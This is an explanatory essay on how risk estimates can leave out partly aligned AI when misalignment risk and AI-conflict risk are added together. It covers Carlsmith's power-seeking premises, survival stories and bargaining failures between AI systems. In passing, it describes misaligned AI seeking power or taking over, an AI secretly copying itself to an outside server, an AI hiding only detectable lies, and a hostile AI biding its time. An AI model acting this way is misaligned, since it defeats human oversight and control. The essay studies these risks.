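# Partly aligned AI in estimates of misalignment risk and conflict risk

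## How two separate estimates can leave out partly aligned AI

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people behind them want. Most research on the risks of advanced AI is about failures of alignment, in which a powerful system pursues goals that nobody meant it to have and, in the worst case, permanently takes control from humans. A smaller body of work is about how powerful AI systems working for different countries or companies might fight or fail to reach a deal. Researchers who study misalignment estimate how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, while those who study conflict often assume that alignment has worked and ask what could still go wrong.

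A partly aligned AI does much of what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, but departs from those wishes in some goals, in some situations or some of the time. Such an AI may never attempt a takeover, in which case it adds nothing to the first estimate. It is also not the well-aligned system that writers on conflict have in mind. Both estimates can therefore leave out futures full of partly aligned AI.

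### Alignment as a yes-or-no property

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gave the definition that much of this literature uses. An AI is aligned with a human operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants. Researchers call this intent alignment, and it concerns only the AI's motives. Christiano compares the AI with a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still count as aligned. So does an AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, if it believed the person preferred apples. Teaching it about the person's real preference would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano acknowledges that the definition is very imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what "what the operator wants" means.

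In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what we want and misaligned if it isn't. His usual example of misalignment is an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. This two-way split does little harm when used to mark out a field of research, but more when used to count possible futures. The definition doesn't settle whether an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants in nine tasks out of ten, or in every task except those that bear on its own replacement.

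Zvi Mowshowitz's *Types and Degrees of Alignment* instead distinguishes degrees of alignment. "Fragile alignment" is what developers already knew how to give language models when he wrote: the system acts in the spirit of the request under familiar conditions but often stops doing so outside them. An AI with "human-level alignment" cares about people roughly as much as people care about one another. "Robust alignment" would hold even in conditions far from anything in training. Partly aligned AI includes the fragile and human-level kinds, along with many others. Mowshowitz names the type and degree of alignment needed to avoid catastrophe as a key point of dispute, and he has doubts about the lower degrees. He thinks fragile alignment may not last once AI systems are smarter than people, because its good properties could fail exactly when they matter. Whether he is right depends on how AI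 systems behave, not on how alignment is defined. If he is, partly aligned worlds soon become badly misaligned, and there are few of them for the two estimates to leave out.

### Bargaining failure between aligned systems

A bargaining failure is an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached. Stefan Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates this with two AI systems that have to divide a territory. One makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the other refuses, there is war. If the two have different standards for an acceptable offer, the second may refuse even though it knows that war will follow, perhaps because it has committed itself to turning down unfair offers to avoid being exploited. Both sides then end up worse off than under an agreement they could have made, even though neither AI has been disloyal to anyone.

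Torges's historical comparison is the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a broad sense both were "aligned" with human values, and they came to the brink of it all the same. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, put the idea more exactly: conflict is costly when there is some outcome that all the agents involved prefer to the one that came about. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

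Torges thinks alignment would rule this out only if the systems had identical goals and both knew it, which he considers unlikely in a world with several competing systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly warns that capable, aligned agents may produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes even when their objectives are arbitrarily similar. Identical goals may not be enough either. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large catalogue of AI risks, includes "miscoordination", in which agents with the same goals still fail to cooperate effectively. These claims are all about what can happen, and none gives a frequency. They do explain why so much writing on AI conflict starts by assuming successful alignment, since the writers want to show that a danger remains even then.

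### The two-term sum

An estimate that starts from such a supposition is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. Suppose it rains on 40% of days, and the bus is late on 25% of rainy days. The chance that a given day brings both rain and a late bus is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. The 25% figure covers only rainy days, so calculating how often the bus is late overall also requires a rate for dry days.

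Estimates of the misalignment danger come as plain probabilities. Joe Carlsmith, in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, along a path of six premises, at about 5%. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 10% over the coming century. A blog essay, The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, begins from Ord's figure, sets it to one side, and asks what *aligned* AGI would do to the chance of war between states. (Not a great deal, the essay tentatively concludes.) A reader who wants one figure for both dangers will naturally put the pieces together like this:

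total risk = P(misalignment catastrophe) + P(alignment succeeds) × P(conflict catastrophe, given that alignment succeeds)

It looks complete, since it seems to cover failure in the first term and success in the second. But what probability theory guarantees is slightly different. Write M for a misalignment catastrophe, C for a conflict catastrophe and A for successful alignment. Then, with no assumptions at all:

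P(M or C) = P(M) + P(not M) × P(C, given not M)

The two-term sum has A where this line has "not M". Those are the same only if every world without a misalignment catastrophe is a world in which alignment succeeded. Otherwise there is a remainder, R: worlds where alignment did not fully succeed and no misalignment catastrophe happened either. With the remainder written out, and taking A and M never to occur together, the full expression is:

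P(M or C) = P(M) + P(A) × P(C, given A) + P(R) × P(C, given R)

The two-term sum omits the last product. This makes no difference if R is empty or if conflict catastrophes cannot happen in R. The second condition is implausible, because if fully aligned AI systems can get into a war by accident, imperfectly aligned ones presumably can too. So the sum is complete only if R is empty, meaning that every world that escapes a misalignment catastrophe counts as a success.

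*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that alignment with the developer is sufficient but not necessary for keeping an AI under control, because safety measures might contain an unaligned system. A footnote adds that researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for highly capable systems. A misaligned AI that stays contained causes no takeover, but it isn't an alignment success either.

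Carlsmith's 5% estimate shows how easily avoiding disaster can be confused with successful alignment. One commenter on his draft objected that 5% implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the commenter like an awful lot of confidence. The arithmetic is right, but the 95% covers only the absence of the disaster. It includes worlds where nobody has built such an AI by 2070, worlds where the AI is misaligned but contained, and worlds where it is aligned well enough to get by. Entering 95% in the sum as the chance that "alignment succeeds" counts all of these worlds as successes.

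### Omission, misassignment and double counting

Partly aligned AI is left out when a forecaster reads both terms strictly. The misalignment term then covers outcomes such as takeovers, the success term covers only fully aligned AI, and partly aligned AI falls under neither. The probabilities of "failure" and "success" then add up to less than 100%, which is easy to miss when the two numbers come from different authors. Standard lists of AI risks encourage forecasters to consider only these two cases. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports a common division into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, with loss of control attached to misalignment. It also argues that humans can lose control through AI-caused disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. Such disruption has no obvious place in an estimate whose author pictured a takeover.

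Misassignment is the opposite slip. Here the forecaster does notice that the probabilities must add up to 100%, so she subtracts the misalignment risk from one, calls the rest success, and multiplies by the conflict rate. The remainder is now in the sum. But that conflict rate was meant for fully aligned AI, so the size of the error is

P(R) × [P(C, given R) − P(C, given A)]

If partly aligned AI were exactly as prone to conflict as fully aligned AI, counting it as fully aligned would not distort the estimate of conflict risk. Partly aligned AI is probably more prone to conflict, but that needs an argument, because a perfectly loyal AI serving a belligerent government will fight that government's war, while a less obedient one might refuse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* acknowledges that aligned agents can do less to help when their principals are badly at odds with one another.

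Researchers on AI conflict mostly set such cases aside. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* covers only unendorsed conflict, which results from decisions that none of the human principals would approve after proper reflection. The case for a positive sign is much stronger for unendorsed conflict. A fully aligned AI can still start a fight that its principal never wanted, and an AI that departs from its principal's wishes can do so in nearly all the same ways and in additional ones.

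Adding an estimate of misalignment risk to an estimate of conflict risk counts a catastrophe twice if it involves both. For example, training might leave a mostly obedient AI with some spite towards its rivals, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among the preferences that make conflict more likely. If the AI then started a ruinous war against its principal's wishes, a forecaster of misalignment would count the war because an unintended goal caused it, and a forecaster of conflict would count it because it was between AI systems.

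The Metasophist runs into a related problem at the end of the essay, conceding that the line between aligned and unaligned AGI could be "quite fluid". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had pointed out that if alignment rests on constraints, leaders in an arms race may be tempted to loosen them to improve performance. In that scenario, rivalry between states produces the unaligned AI, so a resulting disaster could reasonably be counted in either term. Even Christiano's clean definition allows some overlap, because it accepts that an aligned AI may mistakenly build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one, so that A and M both occur. Subtracting the overlap once, or deciding beforehand which kind of event goes in which term, avoids double counting.

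### An invented example with three groups

Every number in this example is invented. It serves only to show how large the errors can be in relation to one another.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI turns out severely misaligned, a 50% chance that it turns out partly aligned, and a 30% chance that it turns out fully aligned. Suppose also that a misalignment catastrophe is certain if AI is severely misaligned and doesn't happen otherwise. The chance of a conflict catastrophe is 10% if AI is partly aligned and 2% if it is fully aligned.

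If the forecaster omits the partly aligned worlds, she applies the 2% rate only to the 30% of worlds that are fully aligned and gets 0.6 percentage points of conflict risk. If she misassigns them to the fully aligned group, she applies the 2% rate to the 80% of worlds that aren't severely misaligned and gets 1.6 points. Applying each group's own rate gives 5.6 points, of which 5.0 come from the partly aligned worlds and 0.6 from the fully aligned ones.

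| Method (invented numbers) | Misalignment risk | Conflict risk | Total | Misalignment risk relative to conflict risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 20% | 0.6% | 20.6% | 33 times |
| Misassignment | 20% | 1.6% | 21.6% | 12.5 times |
| Each group at its own rate | 20% | 5.6% | 25.6% | 3.6 times |

Conflict risk has grown more than ninefold, but the total has risen by only about a quarter, from 20.6% to 25.6%. That increase looks small because estimates of AI risk differ from one another by far more. Conflict risk seemed negligible next to misalignment risk, but it is now more than a quarter as large. This change is hard to see in the total because the 20% from misalignment makes up most of it in every row.

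Double counting makes the total too high rather than too low. If the misalignment forecaster also counts the 5 percentage points of conflict in partly aligned worlds, because she blames imperfect alignment for it, her figure rises to 25% and the sum comes to 30.6% instead of the correct 25.6%. That is a sizeable error in the total, but the ratio of misalignment risk to conflict risk becomes about 4.5 to 1, not far from the correct 3.6 to 1.

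Two terms are enough if the conflict rate is the average across all worlds without a misalignment catastrophe. These make up 80% of worlds, and their average chance of a conflict catastrophe is 5.6 ÷ 80, or 7%, so 80% × 7% gives the correct 5.6%. Errors arise from how the question is worded. A forecaster asked how likely conflict is "if alignment succeeds" will probably picture well-aligned systems and say 2%. If she is asked about conflict "if there is no misalignment catastrophe" and thinks it through, she should say 7%.

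The size of the gap depends heavily on how common partly aligned worlds are. If their share falls to 5% and the fully aligned share rises to 75%, the true conflict risk is 2.0 percentage points, and an estimate that leaves out partly aligned worlds still counts 1.5 points. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz that partial alignment will not last long may reasonably consider the whole problem small.

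### Dividing effort between alignment and conflict

The comparison matters because people use it to decide what to work on. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote its analysis to compare work on intent alignment with technical work aimed specifically at conflict, such as ways for AI systems to audit one another or training that does not select for spite. Conflict work would be redundant if intent alignment were both sufficient and necessary for preventing unendorsed conflict. The Center therefore asks whether conflict could still happen when intent alignment succeeds, and whether anyone could still reduce it when intent alignment fails. Partly aligned AI does not fit neatly into either case. The Center expects the real disagreements to be about quantities, including "the degree to which we need AI systems to be aligned" for conflict work to help.

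The invented numbers show that the treatment of partly aligned AI can change which research a funder should choose. Suppose two research programmes cost the same. One would prevent a hundredth of all misalignment catastrophes, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.20 percentage points. The other would prevent a tenth of all conflict catastrophes. Under omission, the estimated reduction from the conflict programme is 0.06 points, so the alignment programme is clearly the better choice. Under misassignment, it is 0.16 points, and the choice is close. With each group at its own rate, it is 0.56 points, nearly three times the reduction from the alignment programme.

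Counting partly aligned AI properly also strengthens the case for alignment work, so it isn't simply an argument for moving money from alignment to conflict. Suppose better alignment research shifts one percentage point of probability from partly aligned to fully aligned AI. In those worlds, the chance of a conflict catastrophe falls from 10% to 2%, which reduces total risk by 0.08 percentage points. Misassignment misses this reduction because it applies the same 2% rate before and after the shift. Omission leaves these worlds out of the sum before the shift and counts them at a 2% conflict rate afterward, so measured risk rises by 0.02 points even though the actual risk has fallen.

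Besides probabilities, a funder needs to know how bad each catastrophe would be and how much a given sum of money could do about it. Torges writes that the worst bargaining failures could end in human extinction or something worse, and the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the same reason for working on conflict even in worlds where alignment has failed. The example leaves out conflict in the severely misaligned 20% because catastrophe is certain there anyway. Someone who also cares how bad the catastrophe is would have to include conflict in that group in the comparison.

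## Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the worry about misaligned AI into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Joe Carlsmith multiplies these probabilities to reach his figure of about 5%. Because each premise has its own probability, a reader can work out how much of the other 95% comes from each premise being false, and how much of it could belong to partly aligned AI.

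### The six premises

The premises concern what happens by 2070 with AI that has three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. It also understands the world well enough to see what it would gain from having more power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (for advanced, planning and strategically aware). They need not match humans at everything, and one system can consist of many smaller programs working together.

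| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Leaves the chain here | Still in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31.2% | 20.8% |
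| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

The first column of numbers is Carlsmith's, and the other two follow from it by multiplication. For example, the first two premises have a 52% chance of both being true, and he gives premise 3 a 60% chance of being false if they are, so the chance that the first two are true and the third is false is 0.52 × 0.60, or 31.2%. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" in Toby Ord's sense, to mean an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach, even if it doesn't kill everyone.

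### Alignment with respect to power-seeking

Carlsmith calls an AI's behaviour misaligned if its designers did not intend the behaviour and it comes from a problem with the AI's objectives. As in Christiano's definition of intent alignment, an honest mistake doesn't count as misalignment. The designers may not be the AI's principals, so an AI that follows its designers' intentions against a customer's wishes would count as aligned.

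Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if it would not behave in a misaligned way in response to any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it avoids misaligned behaviour on the inputs it will in fact receive. For example, an AI that would start stealing from its owner if a rival government offered it protection is practically aligned, but not fully aligned, if no government ever makes the offer. Developers can therefore achieve practical alignment by limiting an AI's abilities or controlling its circumstances, as well as by giving it better objectives. Carlsmith considers full alignment a much safer goal, though he says that practical alignment is what ultimately matters.

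He then narrows both definitions to power-seeking. In his example, an AI that runs an electrical grid should supply towns A and B, but its flawed objectives lead it to supply only town A during certain storms. This AI is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it is still "PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it never tries to gain power or to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because other misaligned systems can do harm only with the power they already have, and they won't resist when people step in.

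PS-alignment is still a yes-or-no property, and it does not closely match how aligned an AI is. Under Carlsmith's definition, a partly aligned AI can be either PS-aligned or PS-misaligned. The grid AI could neglect town B in every storm and remain PS-aligned, while an AI that served its principal faithfully for ten years and then hid one copy of itself on an outside server would be PS-misaligned.

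How much partly aligned AI counts as PS-aligned depends on the instrumental convergence hypothesis. In Carlsmith's version, an AI that plans strategically in pursuit of flawed objectives will usually seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. If that is right, the grid AI is a rare exception among such systems. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the hypothesis, but he also says it is one of the points where his argument is most likely to mislead. Training might produce an AI that never considers plans for gaining power. Such an AI would have to keep overlooking plans that its own model of the world shows to be useful, which he finds possible but delicate.

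### Where the other 95% goes

Carlsmith's estimates imply a 48% probability that at least one of the first two premises is false, because APS systems are impossible or too expensive by 2070 or because nobody has much reason to build them. In that case, the economy may still run on more specialised AI. That AI could be partly aligned too, but it isn't the kind of agent that writers on AI conflict usually have in mind.

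The 31.2% that leaves at premise 3 covers the cases where practically PS-aligned systems are not much harder to build than misaligned ones that somebody would want to deploy. It is not the probability that alignment succeeds, because premise 3 only compares how hard the two kinds of system are to build. Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult with anything like current machine learning, in which developers select for good performance without directly controlling a system's objectives. He is far less sure that practical PS-alignment will be very difficult. Penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, testing should reveal many problems, and companies have legal and commercial reasons not to deploy systems they don't trust.

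In some of these worlds, AI is fully aligned. In others, it has flawed objectives that never lead it to seek power, or monitoring keeps it out of situations where it would. The AI in those other worlds may well be partly aligned, but Carlsmith's estimate does not separate it from fully aligned AI.

Some of these worlds are still dangerous. A company could deploy a dangerous system by accident even if a safe one was just as easy to build. In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith said premises 2 and 3 were the most likely to be false if the catastrophe happened anyway. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points to his 5% estimate to account for cases like these.

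The damage threshold in premise 4 is $1 trillion in 2021 dollars, totaled across all the AI systems involved. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and that of the Chernobyl disaster at about $770 billion, so AI systems could cause as much damage as Chernobyl by hacking and stealing without making the premise true. He gives several reasons why damage might stay below the threshold: smaller incidents should provide warnings, the AI's abilities and time horizons may be limited, and everyone involved wants to avoid losses that large.

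Partly aligned AI could easily be part of the 7.3% that drops out at this step. After an incident, developers may remove the behaviour they can see and leave the objective behind it in place. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that was punished for lying in training and learned to avoid only the lies people can detect. But the 7.3% also includes worlds where developers see the danger and don't deploy such a system until they have solved the problem. It could even include worlds where a hostile AI with long-term goals behaves well for years while it waits for a better opportunity.

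Carlsmith's estimates give an 8.1% chance that the first four premises hold but premise 5 fails. In that case, alignment has definitely failed somewhere, because misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, but they haven't permanently disempowered humanity. Carlsmith sees a very large gap between those two outcomes. Governments might recall products, ban whole classes of system or sign treaties, much as some countries cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents. People might also find that they can't remove a misaligned AI without unacceptable harm, perhaps because it controls weapons that would make continued fighting extremely destructive, and end up sharing power with it. He calls that situation dire and doubts it would be stable, since the AI would still have reasons to seek more power, so a world that avoids catastrophe by 2070 could still suffer one later.

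An AI in this group may be partly aligned. Carlsmith suggests that training might remove the worst kinds of power-seeking, such as directly harming people, without removing the rest. But an AI with no regard for human wishes would also belong to this group if people caught it in time, in which case humanity would have survived because of its defences rather than the AI's values.

Premise 6 removes the last 0.3%, which is the probability that humans permanently lose power but the future is still good enough not to count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith names "partial alignment" as one possible reason to be optimistic about the AI systems that took over, though he says he hasn't thought about premise 6 very much. Someone who expects nearly aligned AI to produce a nearly good future would move probability from the 5.1% assigned to catastrophe into this 0.3%. Carlsmith discusses whether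 it would in a separate essay on the fragility of value. AI can also be partly aligned in the catastrophic worlds, but the misalignment estimate already includes those worlds.

### Adding a conflict estimate

To add conflict to Carlsmith's figure, a forecaster with an estimate of how likely conflict is "if alignment succeeds" must multiply that estimate by the probability that alignment succeeds. Carlsmith's six premises do not include this probability. Writers on conflict mostly assume intent alignment, which Carlsmith mentions as a promising route to full alignment, but he does not estimate its probability.

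The closest figure is 31.2%, the chance that premise 3 is the first to fail. If she uses it, she omits the 15.7% chance that the first failure comes at a later premise, and she applies a conflict rate meant for loyal systems to AI like the one running the grid. Using the whole 95% would be worse, because more than half of it is the chance that premise 1 or 2 fails.

Carlsmith's numbers limit how much probability lies between full alignment and existential catastrophe. Leaving aside the 48% that drops out at the first two premises, it is at least 8.4%, the probability that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage and no existential catastrophe follows. It is at most 46.9%, which would require that no AI is fully aligned in the scenarios that drop out at premise 3 or later. The share for partly aligned AI is unknown and could be anywhere from zero to 46.9%, because badly misaligned AI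 under firm control also lies between full alignment and catastrophe.

The lower limit also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Many people would call a trillion dollars of damage alone a misalignment catastrophe. By that standard, Carlsmith's estimate would be 13.5%, and the lower limit would fall to zero.

Carlsmith's estimate excludes wars between loyal AI systems. He considers only how to align an AI with one designer or one set of designers. Andrew Critch, another researcher on AI risk, has argued that the field should focus on cases with many AI systems and many people giving them instructions. Carlsmith disagrees and says he would feel substantially better if researchers solved the simpler problem, but he doesn't argue the point. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which misaligned AI does irreparable harm without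 seeking power. If two AI systems started a ruinous war because their principals had told them to win territory, the war would add nothing to the 5%. It would most likely fall in the 31.2% of cases where the first two premises hold and the third fails, which a reader might take for successes.

### Later revisions

Carlsmith is not confident in these numbers. He told commenters on the *Draft report* that using low and high values for each premise gives results from 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate varies between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah applied the same argument with his own numbers for the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he raised to about 4% because he thought he had set premise 4 too low. His estimate is still slightly below Carlsmith's 5%, mainly because he is more optimistic about remedies.

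A critic in the discussion of the *Draft report* suspected that multiplying the probabilities of several steps makes the risk estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability and each extra step lowers the product further. If that happened here, the estimated probability that at least one step fails is too high by the same amount.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't give new figures for the six premises, although *AI probability trees*, a summary of his argument, reports that he no longer fully endorses the old ones. It is therefore unclear what the revision implies for partly aligned AI. Raising only the first two premises, to 100% each, would give a total of 9.9%, and up to 90% of the probability could then lie between full alignment and catastrophe. Doubling only premise 5, to 80%, would give almost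 the same total, 10.3%, but at most about 42% of the probability could then lie between the two.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories* (*Philosophy of AI*), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity might survive the next few thousand years. They describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, powerful AI has goals that would lead it to destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable such systems.

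The alignment story requires much less than intent alignment. Cappelen and colleagues say that survival takes only "AI indifference", meaning that the AI does not want to destroy humanity, either as an end or as a means. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space and forget about Earth. They also include AI systems that seize control of the planet and let people live in something like a wildlife refuge, though they concede that this would not count as survival on some definitions. The alignment story therefore groups AI that is aligned only enough not to kill us with AI that does everything its principals want.

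Cappelen and colleagues also define doom differently from Carlsmith. Their definition covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI holds political control and leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith would say that humanity has been permanently disempowered in that world, and he gives permanent disempowerment a 95% chance of being an existential catastrophe. A forecaster who took the misalignment risk from Carlsmith and the probability of alignment from Cappelen and colleagues would count that world twice, as a disaster and as a success.

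Cappelen and colleagues include conflict between AI systems in their taxonomy of ways humanity might survive. They suggest that several misaligned systems might fail to destroy humanity because they are locked in a stable conflict, and treat this as a limiting case of oversight. An estimate of conflict between aligned systems would not cover this kind of conflict.

They estimate P(doom), their name for the probability that AI destroys humanity, by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this for five imaginary forecasters. For example, a "moderate optimist" gives every story a 50% chance, while an "alignment fan" gives the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%. The table shows these conditional chances converted into shares of all futures, so each row adds up to 100%.

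| Imaginary forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 18% | 36% | 14.4% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 28.5% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 9% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 65.6% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, but Cappelen and colleagues do reject the strong optimist's numbers and argue that P(doom) is at least about 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then keeping P(doom) below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works in the remaining worlds. They also consider a forecaster who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and they report a P(doom) of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure seems to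 be a slip, because 0.75⁴ is about 32%. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, so none of these results is directly comparable with it.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt the alignment story, partly because AI systems will compete with people for resources and partly because power is useful for almost any goal. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict need not end in destruction. Nation-states also favour some people over others and fight one another, but that alone is no reason to think they will wipe out humanity. He adds that we can't infer from power's usefulness how much of it an agent will pursue or what it will give up to get more. For example, a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more.

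Svarc suggests that very capable AI may have a complicated mixture of goals. Some might conflict with what people want, while others might lead it to defer to people, avoid violence or respect agreed procedures. This fairly describes partly aligned AI, though Svarc doesn't say how likely it is. If he is right that such goals can restrain power-seeking, AI of this kind would count as PS-aligned in Carlsmith's sense and would fall under Cappelen and colleagues' alignment story, even though it sometimes goes against its principals' wishes.

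## Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on conflict between intent-aligned AIs

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out wars between loyal AI systems. Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni study such wars in a three-part sequence from September 2022. They wrote it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. They ask whether research specifically on AI conflict could achieve anything that alignment research and ordinary progress in AI would not.

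A war between AI systems can be costly for people without being costly for the AIs. If two AIs wrecked a continent's farmland, people would be harmed whatever the AIs wanted. The war would be costly for the AIs, in Clifton and colleagues' sense, only if there was some other outcome that both preferred. Capable AIs might therefore fight either because fighting isn't costly for them or because it is and they still can't avoid it.

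Whether a conflict is unendorsed depends on what the principals would have thought of it when they deployed the AI. The timing matters because an AI can change its principal's mind. If a president approves a war after years of AI advice have unintentionally warped her judgement, the war can still be unendorsed. A war of conquest that one government really wanted doesn't count as unendorsed, even if the other government never wanted it. Clifton and colleagues leave such wars out because neither alignment research nor technical work on conflict can fix human motives.

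### Why capable AI systems might fight

An example with invented numbers shows how the causes differ. Two AIs, A and B, want a resource worth 100 points. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would lose 20 points by fighting. If each has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect an average of 50 − 20 = 30 points from war. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30.

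Private information can prevent a deal. Say there is a 20% chance that B has a secret weapon that would let it win 80% of the time. With the weapon, B would expect 60 points from war instead of 30. A could offer B 60 points, which B would accept with or without the weapon, and keep 40. Or A could offer 30, which B would accept only without the weapon. The low offer has an 80% chance of giving A 70 points and a 20% chance of leading to war. A expects nothing from that war, since its 20% chance of winning 100 points only makes up for the 20 points it loses by fighting. The low offer still gives A 56 points on average, so A makes it. If war follows, both sides would have done better with 65 points for B and 35 for A.

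B can't prevent this just by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would have the same reason to say so if it didn't. AIs may be better than governments at proving such things, for instance by letting the other side inspect copies of themselves. A commenter on the sequence asked how anyone would know the copy was genuine, and the person who replied conceded that published theory had hardly dealt with the question. Disclosure can also be dangerous, since a rival may exploit what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore study computer agents that can attach conditions to what they reveal, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

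A deal can also fail because neither side trusts the other to keep it. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year may be unable to prove today that it won't demand more then. Binding commitments would help, but they can also cause wars. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may lock in their demands, which total 120% of the resource.

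Clifton and colleagues see two obstacles to solving these problems with better technology. Competitive pressure may make it too risky to adopt tools for cooperation early on, when several AIs are gaining power at once. Fundamental computational limits may also restrict what one AI can prove to another.

Honest AIs that keep their promises still have to choose one deal out of many. In his 2021 article, Torges calls this a mixed-motive coordination problem. One AI might favour the split with the largest total gain while the other insists on equal shares, and both rules are reasonable. The AIs may also start from different beliefs about each other, so that one mistakes the other's serious threat for a bluff. Torges argues that greater intelligence would not remove either problem, because reason alone doesn't determine which standard of fairness or starting beliefs to adopt.

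Torges's evidence from human behaviour comes partly from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The average offer was usually 42% to 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. AIs trained separately by different companies might likewise end up with different ideas of a fair offer. Torges also cites studies in which people cooperated less with players from other cultures, but he considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers would also explain it.

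The remaining cause is a preference for conflict. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. This includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group. They explain that spite makes an agent mind war less, because the rival suffers too, and value victory more, because the rival ends up with less.

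The example can show how much this matters. Let each AI have a 50% chance of winning again, and let each point that its rival receives count as a loss of *s* points. War is then worth 30 − 30*s* to each AI, and a share of *x* points is worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*). An AI prefers the deal to war only if

*x* > (30 + 70*s*) / (1 + *s*)

Without spite, each AI needs more than 30 points. If *s* is 0.5, each needs more than about 43, so far fewer splits are acceptable to both. If *s* is 1, each needs more than 50, so no split can satisfy both, and better proof and firmer promises don't help. By their own standards, the AIs then lose nothing by going to war, though war still destroys 40 points' worth of things that people might have valued.

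### The fault tree for intent-aligned systems

In the final part of the sequence, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), Clifton and colleagues assume that alignment has worked and ask how unendorsed conflict could still occur. They borrow a distinction from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a safe AI must be intent-aligned and also competent at pursuing its own aims after deployment. They then draw a fault tree, the kind of diagram engineers use to trace an accident back to the failures that combined to cause it. In words, unendorsed conflict requires:

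(the AI lacks a cooperative capability *or* misunderstands its principal's preferences) *and* consulting the principal fails to prevent the conflict

Consultation is an important safeguard because an AI that is trying to do what its principal wants should check before doing anything irreversible, such as starting a destructive war. Clifton and colleagues admit that the sequence has few concrete examples, so the stories below use invented details to illustrate their categories.

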